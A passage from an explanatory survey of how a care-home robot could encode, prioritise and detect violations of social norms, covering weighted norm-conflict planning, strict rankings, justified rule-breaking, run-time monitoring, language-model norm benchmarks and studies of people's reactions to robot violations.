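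Their logic handles the invoice with three rules. The first creates the duty to pay when the invoice arrives, the second ends it once the customer pays, and the third records a violation if the duty is still in force when the time runs out. If the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20, the duty ends on day 21 without a violation. If the customer doesn't pay, the third rule records a violation on day 31 and the duty continues. For the cake, the first rule changes so that the duty ends on the day of the wedding.

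Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by four features: whether something must be achieved or maintained, whether the norm is an obligation or a permission, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the norm continues after the deadline. They reject seven of the 16 possible combinations as senseless. For example, a duty to maintain something until a date cannot continue after that date.

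Some medicines are still useful after their deadline, and others are not. A resident still wants a painkiller that is twenty minutes late, but a sedative for a 15:00 scan is useless at 15:30. A dose that is several hours late may be dangerous if the next one is nearly due. The home should therefore store an instruction with each deadline for what the robot does after missing it: deliver anyway, cancel, or ask a nurse. A scheduling program that deletes all expired tasks would cancel late doses that residents still need.

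### Costs that grow with strength and time

When a robot can't obey all its norms, Malle and colleagues recommend that it use the strength of each norm to keep violations as minor as possible. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, developed a method that also accounts for how long each violation lasts.

They model the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices with uncertain results. The model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a starting state. For the care-home robot, a state might be "in corridor B at 22:10 with tablets, two people talking ahead". If the robot waits, there might be a 30% chance that the people will move on within a minute. A policy specifies what the robot does in each state, and planning means finding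 a good policy.

The method then works as follows:

1. The designer writes each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where w is a positive weight and φ is an LTL formula.
2. A program turns each formula into an automaton, which is a small state machine that tracks progress towards fulfilling or breaking the formula.
3. The planner combines the states of the world with the states of all the automata.
4. At every time step, the robot chooses an ordinary action and also whether to keep or suspend each norm. A suspended norm's automaton stays where it is, and the robot incurs a cost of w.
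5. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

The fourth step is needed because no policy can satisfy norms that conflict. Without it, every policy would have a zero probability of success, and the planner couldn't tell a small violation from a disaster. The total cost is

Σ γᵗ × (the weights of all norms suspended at step t)

where the sum runs over all time steps t. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1, which reduces the cost of later violations and keeps the total finite.

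Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shared two rooms with a person. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to people who are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and not to let people be injured (40,000). They set γ to 0.99.

In one scenario, a puddle that could damage the robot would evaporate in three steps. Waiting carried a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, compared with 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waited. In another, broken glass lay on the floor, and the person had a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step carried a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage.

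In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone. The expected cost of interrupting the call was 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, where 0.8 is the chance that the call was still in progress when the robot arrived. Leaving the glass on the floor for ever added 100. The total of 103.96 was lower than the cost of vacuuming, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass where it was.

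That choice depends on the discount factor. A permanently dirty floor carries a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 but 1,000 when γ is 0.999. With γ at 0.999, the robot would have vacuumed up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. Discounting is especially unsuitable for confidentiality. If each step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, a disclosure ten minutes from now counts for about 0.24% as much as one made immediately.

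The method also penalises the robot for the time it spends in violation, which may be very different from how long the harm lasts. Suppose the care-home robot uses the sizes of its grades as weights, 0.96 for confidentiality and 0.63 for night quiet, with the same one-second steps. Telling a visitor a diagnosis takes three seconds and adds a penalty of just under 3. Ten minutes of noise adds about 63, so a robot that had to choose between them would disclose the diagnosis.

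The designer can correct this by writing the formula as "no visitor knows a diagnosis from the robot", which describes the result instead of the act. The violation then lasts as long as the visitor knows the diagnosis, and its penalty rises to 96. An assessor should therefore check whether each formula describes an act or a lasting state.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method only in simulation, where the robot knew all the probabilities and the designers supplied every formula and weight. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms. Five norms give 32 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at each step, and twenty give more than a million. A robot with many norms would need a way to ignore those irrelevant at the moment.

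### Adding costs or ranking norms

The weights in the vacuum-cleaner test range from 1 to 40,000, but on Malle's measured scale of norm strength, the mean for "forbidden" is only about twice that for "suggested". If a robot simply adds up those means, a few mild violations will outweigh a serious one.

Suppose a visitor is blocking the corridor and refuses to move until the robot tells him his neighbour's diagnosis. The only other route would interrupt two conversations. Each interruption is "objectionable", with a mean of 5.89, so the two add up to 11.78. Revealing the diagnosis is "forbidden", but its mean of 10.58 is lower than 11.78, so the robot reveals it.

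Malle's data don't justify adding the means in this way. With evenly spaced grades, it would take three interruptions, not two, to outweigh the disclosure. Larger gaps between the weights raise the number of interruptions needed but don't remove the problem. Even in the vacuum-cleaner test, 8,001 interruptions at a weight of 5 would outweigh one injury at 40,000.

A strict ranking prevents violations of lower norms from adding up to outweigh a violation of a higher one. The robot first compares its plans on the highest norm and considers the next norm only if the plans are equal on the first. If confidentiality ranks above not interrupting, no number of interrupted conversations can justify a disclosure. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks (2019) rank rules in this way.

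Under a strict ranking, a trivial gain on a high norm outweighs any loss on the norms below it. Suppose punctual medicine ranks above night quiet. One plan brings the tablets 40 seconds late in silence, and another brings them 39 seconds late but wakes everyone on the corridor. The robot chooses the second plan to save one second. Small probabilities cause a similar problem. Any conversation with a visitor carries a tiny risk that the robot will reveal something confidential, so a robot that ranked confidentiality first might refuse to talk to visitors at all, even to tell them about a fire.

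The home can reduce this problem by grouping violations into bands. If it counts anything less than five minutes late as on time, the two plans are equal on punctuality and the robot chooses the quiet one. The robot might still wake people along the corridor to arrive 4 minutes 59 seconds late instead of 5 minutes 1 second late. The home should therefore put the boundaries where the consequences change, such as when a drug stops being safe to give.

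Ranking and adding can also be combined. Kasenberg and Scheutz outline a scheme that applies a preference order first and uses weights only between norms of equal rank, but the program they tested uses weights throughout, and they leave strict orderings to future work. A care home could put confidentiality and medicine in the top tier, night quiet in the second, and interruptions and greetings in the third. The robot would add the weights of violations within a tier but never let a lower tier outweigh a higher one. It would still need bands, and somebody would have to decide what happens when the two top norms conflict. If there is time, the robot should ask a nurse.

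### Justified violations

Even a well-ranked set of norms can lead to a bad result in an unforeseen situation. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue that artificial agents should therefore be able to reason about the values their norms serve, and break a norm when following it would defeat those values. In their example, bollards keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it, but they also keep out the ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. Similarly, muting a home robot's loudspeaker from 22:00 to 06:00 prevents the robot from calling for help when it finds a resident on the floor.

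An agent must also decide how to break the norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a British driver who finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane. The driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. An oncoming driver has the same five options, so there are 25 combinations, which Bench-Capon and Modgil compare by their effects on each driver's safety and progress and on pedestrians' safety. If a car is coming, most people would obey the law and stop. If the road is clear, moving into the right-hand lane is better than stopping, because the driver makes progress at no risk to anyone. It is also better than mounting the pavement, where there might be pedestrians.

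The robot that finds a resident on the floor at 03:00 can reason similarly. A loud alarm would bring help but wake other residents, while a silent message to the night nurse might bring help just as fast. The robot has no reason to break the norm of quiet if the message works, but the alarm is justified if nobody answers.

A robot that is allowed to decide when its norms don't apply can decide wrongly. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose giving it an ordering of values that its society accepts, derived from court decisions or from stories with a moral. They concede that more than one ordering may be acceptable, and they give examples of their proposal but don't test it. A home can reduce the risk by writing foreseeable emergencies into the norm as exceptions, such as "keep quiet at night, except to summon help for someone in danger". Sounding the alarm is then not a violation, and the robot has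 to use its own judgement only in cases nobody anticipated.

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, May 2026) tested one way to control that judgement. PAVE is a program structure for simulated characters that a large language model controls, and it has four stages: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation. The program first extracts the relevant facts from a scene, such as hazards, other people's behaviour and the distance to anyone in authority. The model then scores five things from 1 to 100: the risk of detection, what others are doing, what others think one should do, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of doing so.

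Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a permitted action would achieve the same result. If the legitimacy score is below the character's threshold, the model's instructions require the character to comply, however large the benefit of breaking the rule. Otherwise, the character may break it. In the last stage, the character acts, breaking only the rule that prevents the action, and nearby characters can see what it did.

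Yehia and colleagues ran three scenarios in a simulated town, five times each, with ten characters and four language models. In one scenario, a fire forced eight characters to evacuate through a junction with a red light. Characters using GPT-4o with PAVE broke the traffic rule at 81% of opportunities and returned to normal compliance about four time steps after leaving the fire area. Characters without PAVE broke the rule at 12% of opportunities, and some queued at the red light during the fire. The older program, without PAVE, rated events by how socially unusual they were, so it gave the fire an average importance of 29 out of 100, compared with 87 with PAVE.

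Removing the legitimacy check showed how much depended on it:

| Behaviour with GPT-4o | PAVE | PAVE without the check | Without PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied jaywalkers when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

With PAVE, the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini broke the rule at 62% of the opportunities in the fire and obeyed officers 71% of the time.

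These results support separating legitimacy from convenience, but they don't yet show that a robot could judge legitimacy in a real building. The prompt instructs the model to comply when the score is low, so the low rate of jaywalking partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The accuracy of the scores is harder to establish. Thirty human raters gave the legitimacy judgements an average of 5.97 out of 7, but they were rating excerpts from obvious cases such as a fire. Yehia and colleagues note that they tested no disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. A care home robot could face conflicting authorities if a nurse and a resident's son gave it opposite orders.

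PAVE also bases each character's threshold for breaking a rule on its personality, so cautious characters need a stronger reason. This suits simulations of a varied population. For a care home robot, there is more reason to base the threshold on the strength of the norm, with a low threshold for skipping a greeting and a very high one for disclosing a diagnosis.

A robot that knowingly breaks a norm can record the norm, the reason and the time as it makes the decision, without waiting for a frown or a complaint to reveal the violation. It still owes a response even if the violation was justified, because the residents it woke still lost sleep. Logicians call an obligation "contrary-to-duty" if it arises when someone breaks another obligation. Hashmi and colleagues include such duties under compensation, meaning obligations that make amends for a violation.

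Some of these duties seem to contradict the original norm. Suppose the home's norms are "make no noise at night" and "if you do sound the alarm, keep it short". A short alarm is still noise, so once the alarm starts, the robot has a duty to do something it must not do. Standard deontic logic treats that as a contradiction. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) develops a logic that accepts both the prohibition and the duty as long as the agent has violated one of them. With such a logic, the robot can keep treating the noise as a violation while the alarm sounds, so it still has a reason to switch the alarm off when the nurse arrives.

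## Checking the robot's conduct against norms it already holds

A robot can log a norm violation as it acts if the violation is deliberate, but most are accidental, such as when a wheel squeaks or the robot drives between two people without noticing that they are talking. To find accidental violations, the robot needs a four-step self-check. It recognises the context, activates the norms that apply there, compares the record of its actions with each norm, and returns "kept", "broken" or "not yet decided".

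### Recognising the context

A norm's condition might be "a visitor is present", but a camera supplies only pixels, so the robot has to turn its sensor data into statements it can match against its norms. *SONAR* (Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a complete control architecture that does this. Some programs collect data from the sensors, and others combine the data into beliefs every 0.2 seconds in the implemented version. For example, to form the belief that a man named Davide said hello, the robot has to recognise his face through the camera and the word through the microphones.

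Each obligation or prohibition in SONAR has a condition, a label marking which of the two it is, and the action or goal it concerns. The condition of the greeting norm is that a person is at a social distance, the situation is social, and the robot hasn't greeted them yet. When the robot believes all of this, it adopts the goal of greeting the person. Once it has greeted them, the condition is false and the norm no longer applies.

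Words such as "near" have no sharp boundary, so SONAR also uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of 2 metres might count as "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. These degrees describe how well each word fits the distance, which the robot may know exactly, whereas a probability describes the robot's uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the person at the door is a visitor. A designer should therefore store degrees and probabilities separately.

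In a care home, people's roles are probably harder to recognise than times or places. A nurse who comes in on her day off to see her mother, for example, is a visitor. The robot needs a default for each norm when it can't recognise someone's role. For confidentiality, it should treat the person as a visitor, because withholding a diagnosis from a nurse usually causes only a short delay. It can treat the same person as staff when deciding whether to greet them, since hardly anyone minds an extra greeting.

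### Kept, broken or not yet decided

Run-time verification is the branch of computer science that checks a system's behaviour while it runs. A program called a monitor compares the record of events so far with a formal rule. The record is unfinished, so the monitor needs three verdicts. It returns "broken" if no later events could satisfy the rule, "kept" if no later events could break it, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

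| Norm | "Kept" from the moment when | "Broken" from the moment when |
|---|---|---|
| Greet staff | The robot greets the person | The person has passed without a greeting |
| Do not cut between two people talking | The conversation ends or the robot has gone another way | The robot crosses between them |
| Keep quiet at night | 06:00 arrives with no noise over the limit | The first noise over the limit occurs |
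| Bring medicine by the promised time | The robot delivers it in time | The promised time passes without a delivery |
| Do not tell visitors a diagnosis | Never | The robot tells a visitor |

If an assessor finds "kept" in the log next to the confidentiality norm, which has no end date, the monitor has a fault.

A robot can also fail to notice violations that consist of not acting. Many programs run a check only when something happens, such as a door opening or a command finishing. If a robot has promised to be somewhere by 15:00 and is still in its charging bay, no such event occurs, so the check never runs and the robot doesn't notice that it has broken its promise. The designer can prevent this by having the clock trigger a check at every deadline.

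The record must also contain what the robot did, which can differ from what it planned or wrote. In *LUDIUS*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated household robot. In one episode, a woman has told the robot in confidence that a friend will be visiting, and her husband asks about it. One model wrote a discreet reply but never issued the command to speak, so the husband heard nothing. A monitor that read the text would have recorded an answer the robot never gave.

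Kim and colleagues score actions with three kinds of check. The first tests only the final state, the second passes if a condition held at any point, and the third passes only if the condition held throughout. Suppose a resident asks the robot to leave her notebook where it is. If the robot moves the notebook and later puts it back, it passes the first check but fails the third. The designer has to choose the right kind of check for each norm. Quiet at night has to be maintained throughout, so it needs the third kind. These checks give a pass or fail after an episode has ended, so a robot that checks itself during the night also needs a "not yet decided" result.

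### When the evidence is uncertain

Suppose the home's limit for night noise is 55 dB and the robot measures its own noise at 58 dB. The measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 dB. The reading is (58 − 55)/3 = 1 standard deviation above the limit, so the chance that the true level exceeded the limit is about 0.84.

For a violation, the robot must also be in a context where the norm applies. It may be unsure whether it was still in the bedroom corridor or already in the laundry, where noise is allowed. If it estimates a 0.9 chance that the norm applied, the chance of a violation is 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.76.

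Multiplying is correct only if the two uncertainties are independent. If the laundry machines are loud, a high reading makes it more likely that the robot was in the laundry, so 0.76 is too high.

The figure of 0.84 also doesn't account for the robot's usual noise level. Suppose its noise on similar trips averages 50 dB, with a standard deviation of 3 dB. The past trips and the new reading are then equally informative, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 54 dB, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 dB. The chance that the noise exceeded 55 dB falls to about 0.32, and the chance of a violation to about 0.29. A designer should include the usual level in the estimate if the robot's condition hasn't changed, but not if a wheel may have started to squeak since the last trip.

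Taking more readings reduces the uncertainty about the noise level but not about the robot's location. If four independent readings average 58 dB, the standard deviation of that average is 1.5 dB, and the chance that the noise exceeded the limit rises to about 0.98. The chance of a violation rises only to 0.88, and no microphone could raise it above 0.9 because the location is still uncertain. At that point, the home would gain more by improving the robot's estimate of its location.

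The robot still needs a rule for when to report a violation. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if the robot reports and p × M if it doesn't, so it should report when p is greater than F/(F + M). If missing a noise violation is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2, and the robot should report when p is 0.76. If missing a skipped greeting is a quarter as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.8, and the robot should not report it when p is 0.76. Stronger norms should generally have lower thresholds.

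Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each check is fairly accurate. A robot that takes one reading per second from 22:00 to 06:00 takes 28,800 in a night. If the true level is 50 dB and the errors are independent, about 4.8% of the readings, or nearly 1,400, would exceed 55 dB. The home should therefore state its limit as an average over, say, ten seconds, and treat sudden bangs separately.

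The log should hold both a verdict and a level of confidence, because a probability of 0.76 is different from "not yet decided". The robot can wait to see whether it delivers the medicine on time, but waiting won't show how loud the corridor was at 22:10.

### How SONAR uses its norms

SONAR checks its actions before carrying them out. Its decision-making program follows the belief–desire–intention model, in which an agent uses its beliefs about the world to select goals and then commits to plans for reaching them. In each cycle, the program works out which norms apply, which goals and actions they require or prohibit, and which plan to follow. Other rules adjust how the robot acts, such as how loudly and quickly it speaks. Checking before acting can prevent a violation, but the robot still needs to check afterwards, because its wheels may squeak on a route that was expected to be quiet.

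A care home would need to change some of this design. SONAR labels each norm as an obligation or a prohibition but gives it no strength, so it can't distinguish "suggested" from "required". Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad instead fixed an order of priority that puts greetings first, above commands to the robot such as shutting down. That may suit a robot built for conversation, but greeting is the weakest of the care home's five norms. SONAR's short-term memory also deletes anything older than a minute by default, so the home would have to store a promise made at 14:00 somewhere more permanent.

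Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad tested SONAR in casual conversations between people and Nao, a small humanoid robot, and published a data set of 50 conversations. People trusted the SONAR robot more than a robot with no explicit awareness of norms, and found interactions with it more positive and enjoyable. In computer simulations, SONAR also learned suitable behaviour for different societies from relatively little data. It adjusted what words such as "medium distance" mean, without learning any new prohibitions or obligations.

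The comparison robot also lacked proactive behaviour, so people may have preferred the SONAR robot because it took the initiative rather than because it followed norms. Higher trust also doesn't show that a robot catches its own violations, since people might trust a robot just as much if it missed all of them but chatted pleasantly.

### How well current models supply the norms

Writing every norm by hand is slow, so a designer might hope that a large language model has already learned them. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The tasks included queuing, turning off taps, asking for directions without interrupting a conversation, and staying out of private bedrooms. In every scene, the robot could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. A violation counted even if the robot reached its goal.

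GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each planned the robot's actions under three conditions. The first gave them only the goal, such as going to a bin across the road. The second added a broad category ("Please follow traffic rules"), and the third stated the rule, which was to use the crosswalk.

| All three models | Followed the norm | Followed it and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 24.7% | 20.3% |
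| Category cue | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, mostly by breaking the norm. Results differed widely between tasks. Stating the rule raised compliance from 0.7% to 71.3% for private bedrooms, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% for crossing the road.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%, though nobody checked separately whether those norms were relevant. A description of the relevant facts in the scene, such as a running tap, raised it to 67.1%, close to the 70.4% it achieved with the rule stated. This suggests that the model had often learned the norm but failed to recognise that it applied to the scene. However, not all the descriptions were neutral. The one for private bedrooms gave a strong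 hint by telling the model to consider whether it should enter.

A program scored most of the tasks from the robot's actions, and a language model judged what the robot said in four of them. One human annotator agreed with the automatic scores on 238 of 240 outputs from those four tasks, though the annotator could see which model and cue had produced each output. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show how many people would demand that a robot follow each norm. Some people probably wouldn't expect a robot to wash a bowl straight after eating from it, which the models never did without a cue.

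LUDIUS gives the model the household's rules from the start. It has 750 scored episodes across six simulated weeks, 100 of which follow a Korean family with its own customs for the Lunar New Year. In the other households' norm episodes, the robot must do what someone asks without breaking the rules, so refusing also counts as a failure. For example, if a resident asks for the news at 23:10 in a house that bans loudspeakers after 22:00, the robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound.

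| Model | Episodes passed with the Korean family |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% |
| Kimi K3 (best open model) | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 37% |

A model might pass because it learned Korean customs in training, so Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for instance by having the robot serve children before elders. Across seven models, this gave 77 combinations of model and episode. The models had passed 57 of these under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 under the reversed rules. In the remaining case, Gemini used up its allowed calls on repeated memory searches. This is good evidence that these models follow the rules they are given, at least on etiquette. It doesn't show how they would handle a house rule that required something they treat as seriously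 wrong.

Human agreement was also high on the criteria for judging the robot's replies. Three annotators scored 50 items from these criteria and all agreed on 45. The language model used as the judge matched the majority of annotators on 46.

These scores are higher than NormAct's, but the models are newer and the surrounding software helped them. On the three general household weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2% of episodes with a minimal interface and 79.5% with better tools, memory and instructions. The confidentiality norm depends on adjusting what to disclose according to who is asking. In those weeks, this was among the skills with the lowest pass rates, which averaged between 63% and 68% across six leading models.

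Robots can also break a norm by misunderstanding which object someone means. If a person making drinks asks for "a mug", they want a clean one, but a person clearing up probably wants a dirty one. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested this with written scenes. They showed 120 scenes to 210 people and kept the 51 in which the object favoured by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then generated 9,000 variations.

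The tests covered twelve models from 2024 and 2025, which are now old. GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57.0% of the scenes from the description alone. A more formal description raised this to 59.6%, and adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. For Qwen-2.5 14B, the list raised accuracy from 45.1% to 80.4%. Llama-3 3B reached only 26.6% even with the list.

People agreed much less here than in the other two studies. Between 31% and 65% of answers, depending on the norm, named only the expected object. Kappa was at most 0.215, which is a little misleading because kappa tends to be low when nearly everyone answers alike. For serving with clean items, about 92% of answers included the expected object, sometimes along with others. Still, a model that chose a different object may have matched the answers of a sizeable minority of people. The list also contained the norms that defined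 the right answers, so the score of 99.6% mostly shows that GPT-4.1 can apply a rule it has just read.

All three studies support giving the robot the home's norms in writing instead of relying on what a model learned in training. But they measure how well models choose actions, while a self-check has to judge actions already taken. Abrams and colleagues describe a pilot study by He and colleagues (2024) that is closer to this task. It gave ChatGPT-4 written sequences of household actions and asked whether the agent had violated a given norm. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 100%, so even with the norm supplied, the model was more reliable for some norms than others.

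### Checking a request before acting

Suppose a nurse tells a robot to take towels to room 12, where a "Do Not Disturb" sign hangs on the door. She assumes that the robot may go in. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot compare such assumptions with its own picture of the world, which they call the world state. It includes physical facts, data from connected devices, and the norms and permissions that apply. The robot could therefore store the sign both as an object on the door and as a withdrawn permission to enter.

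GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, first lists the assumptions behind the request, possible problems with it, and the evidence needed to confirm or rule out those problems. The robot then gathers that evidence, for example by looking at the door or consulting a list of permissions. In a second call, the model removes every problem that the evidence doesn't support. If a conflict remains, the robot can ask, refuse or suggest an alternative, such as leaving the towels outside.

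Zhang and colleagues define a mismatch as a condition that the person assumes to be true but the robot's world state does not support. This definition treats "false" and "unknown" alike. If the person assumes there is no sign, the robot finds a mismatch whether it sees a sign or can't tell if there is one. That caution suits a bedroom door or a confidential record. For a mild norm, it would produce many needless questions, so a home robot might apply it only to strong norms.

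Zhang and colleagues tested whether the system could identify mismatches in ten everyday cases, some visible to a camera and others hidden. They report that it produced the expected results, and that its reliability depended on how it represented the scene and on later verification. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, since a system that failed a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. The framework also includes rules for repairing a mismatch, but the test did not measure whether people accept the repair. A request to enter a private area is used to illustrate a norm mismatch, but this example doesn't show how often a robot would overlook a real sign in a dim corridor.

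### What a self-check cannot find

A self-check can't find a violation of a norm that the robot lacks. If nobody told the care-home robot to knock, it can enter bedrooms unannounced for months without logging a violation. Inferring the missing norm is a separate task, which usually starts when someone objects.

Violations caused by a misread context are harder for the robot to detect, because its self-check can repeat the same mistake. Suppose the robot's clock is an hour slow after the change to summer time. The robot plays its chime too late, at 22:30, but its self-check finds nothing wrong because it uses the same clock, which shows 21:30. An independent source, such as the building's own clock or a sound meter on the wall, would help, but running the same check more often wouldn't. An assessor can also stage known violations, including some with a wrong clock or a visitor in a nurse's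 tunic, and count how many the robot misses.

The robot cannot sense some effects of its behaviour. Its microphone may record 50 dB in the corridor while its rumble travels through the floor into a bedroom and wakes the resident. Disclosure is particularly hard to check, because the violation depends on what another person learns. If the robot tells a visitor that it is bringing a resident her donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, a visitor who knows the drug will learn the resident's diagnosis. A monitor that searches the speech log for diagnoses will miss this, because the robot never named one. The robot might notice the violation only if it could interpret the visitor's reaction.

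## Detecting a violation from people's reactions

A self-check covers only the norms the robot already holds, and it repeats any mistake the robot has made about the context. People nearby may know a norm that the robot lacks, and they often react when the robot breaks it. Their reactions come after very different delays:

| Delay | Typical reactions | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A glance, a frown or smile, a gasp, a step back | Two residents stop talking and lean away as the robot drives between them |
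| Minutes | A correction, a protest, a question | A nurse asks the robot where the 15:00 tablets are |
| Days to months | Avoidance, a complaint, disuse | A daughter complains that the robot revealed her mother's diagnosis |

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of research on robot failures, lists effects on people's gaze, facial expression, head and body movement, and speech. During a conversation, people may also change the subject, repeat a question, pronounce words with exaggerated care, or fall silent.

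Fast reactions don't always look like disapproval. Giuliani and colleagues found that people in their videos of error situations often smiled and moved their heads but made few gestures. According to the workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, the same team found that people sometimes stopped moving as an error began. In another of the team's studies, people liked a deliberately faulty robot better than one that worked perfectly.

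### Reactions to staged violations

Shannon Yasuda, Brian Scassellati and colleagues compared three norm violations in an experiment with 80 people from around Yale University. Each person played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a Nao robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled. The first two times the robot lost between rounds 11 and 20, it changed its hand to the winning gesture, swore, insulted the player, or said that it needed to stretch its hand, depending on the player's group. The stretch was the control because it broke no norm.

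All three violations drew visible emotion more often than the stretch did. Cursing and insults amused more people than cheating did, while cheating produced more anger, confusion and surprise. Cheating was also the only violation that clearly made people talk more.

| What the robot did | Share of a player's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 35.5% |
| Insulted the player | 15.1% |
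| Swore | 10.1% |
| Stretched its hand | 6.5% |

Two rounds are 6.7% of the game, so the control group talked about as much during them as at any other time. The difference between cheating and insulting was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). People also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points in the cheating group, so some cheated players probably said very little.

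A detector that looks only for anger would miss most reactions to swearing and insults. Amusement doesn't mean that the robot behaved acceptably. A nurse may laugh when the robot swears in front of a resident's family and still never want it to happen again.

Two weaknesses limit what the experiment shows about facial reactions. Scassellati and colleagues kept the coders of the written answers unaware of each player's group, but don't report doing so for the coders of facial expressions. The robot also used exactly the same curse or insult both times, which may have weakened the second reaction.

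Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tested four other violations. Sixty people competed with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, to find objects in a laboratory, and believed they would earn two dollars for each one. For half of them, Fetch rammed boxes marked "Fragile", kept searching during the participant's turn, made a loud noise where people had to keep quiet, and finally stole a cup from the participant's tray. For the other half, it broke no norms.

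All 30 people in the first group noticed the ramming and the theft. Two missed the overlong turn, and two others missed the noise. On video, this group spoke more and showed more anger, surprise and amusement than the control group, but did not move noticeably more. The written answers link reactions to particular violations, which the video counts don't do because they compare the groups overall. People described shock at the ramming, impatience at the overlong turn, and anything from amusement to bewilderment at the noise. The theft annoyed many of them and made some feel betrayed, though others found it funny.

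Participants also rated how much each violation bothered them. Only the overlong turn and the theft averaged above 4 out of 7, and these were the two that left participants themselves worse off. If this pattern holds generally, people's reactions are a biased guide to a norm's strength. For example, a visitor who learns a neighbour's diagnosis loses nothing and may show no displeasure. However, the violations always came in the same order, with the theft last, so irritation may have built up over the game.

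Sensors worn on one hand measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and variation in the time between heartbeats (heart-rate variability), which tends to fall under stress. Skin conductance peaked more often during all four violations than while the same people sat reading. In the control group, it stayed close to the reading level during the equivalent turns. Heart-rate variability changed in the expected direction, but not significantly.

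Lawrence had usable sensor data from only 25 of the 60 people, partly because a sensor was faulty for the first 20. The main tests also compared each group with its own readings at rest, not with the other group. Even a reliable rise in skin conductance would show only that a person is aroused. For three of the four violations, skin conductance did not differ significantly from the level these people reached while playing a fast video game. A sudden loud noise can also startle people when it violates no norm.

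*The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception of and Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reports questionnaire results from the same experiment, so an assessor should count the thesis and the paper as one piece of evidence.

### A coffee robot in a university corridor

People in a laboratory can't easily walk away or look at their phones. To study reactions outside the laboratory, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. Some faults were planned, such as leaving out the capsule, failing to grip the cup or not pressing the button, and others were unplanned. All of these were robot errors, and few people would call a missing capsule a norm violation.

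The study recorded 49 people in 39 interactions, 13 of them with groups. People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. On average, the first reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error became recognisable, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. This wide spread suggests that most reactions came sooner than the average and a few came very late. A robot that watched faces for only five seconds after each action would miss the late reactions.

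The coders knew when each error had happened and then looked for a reaction, so the figure of 42 out of 43 isn't a detection rate. A robot has to work out from a reaction whether there was an error, and people also smile and lean in when nothing has gone wrong.

| Signal | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
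| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Helping the robot physically | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

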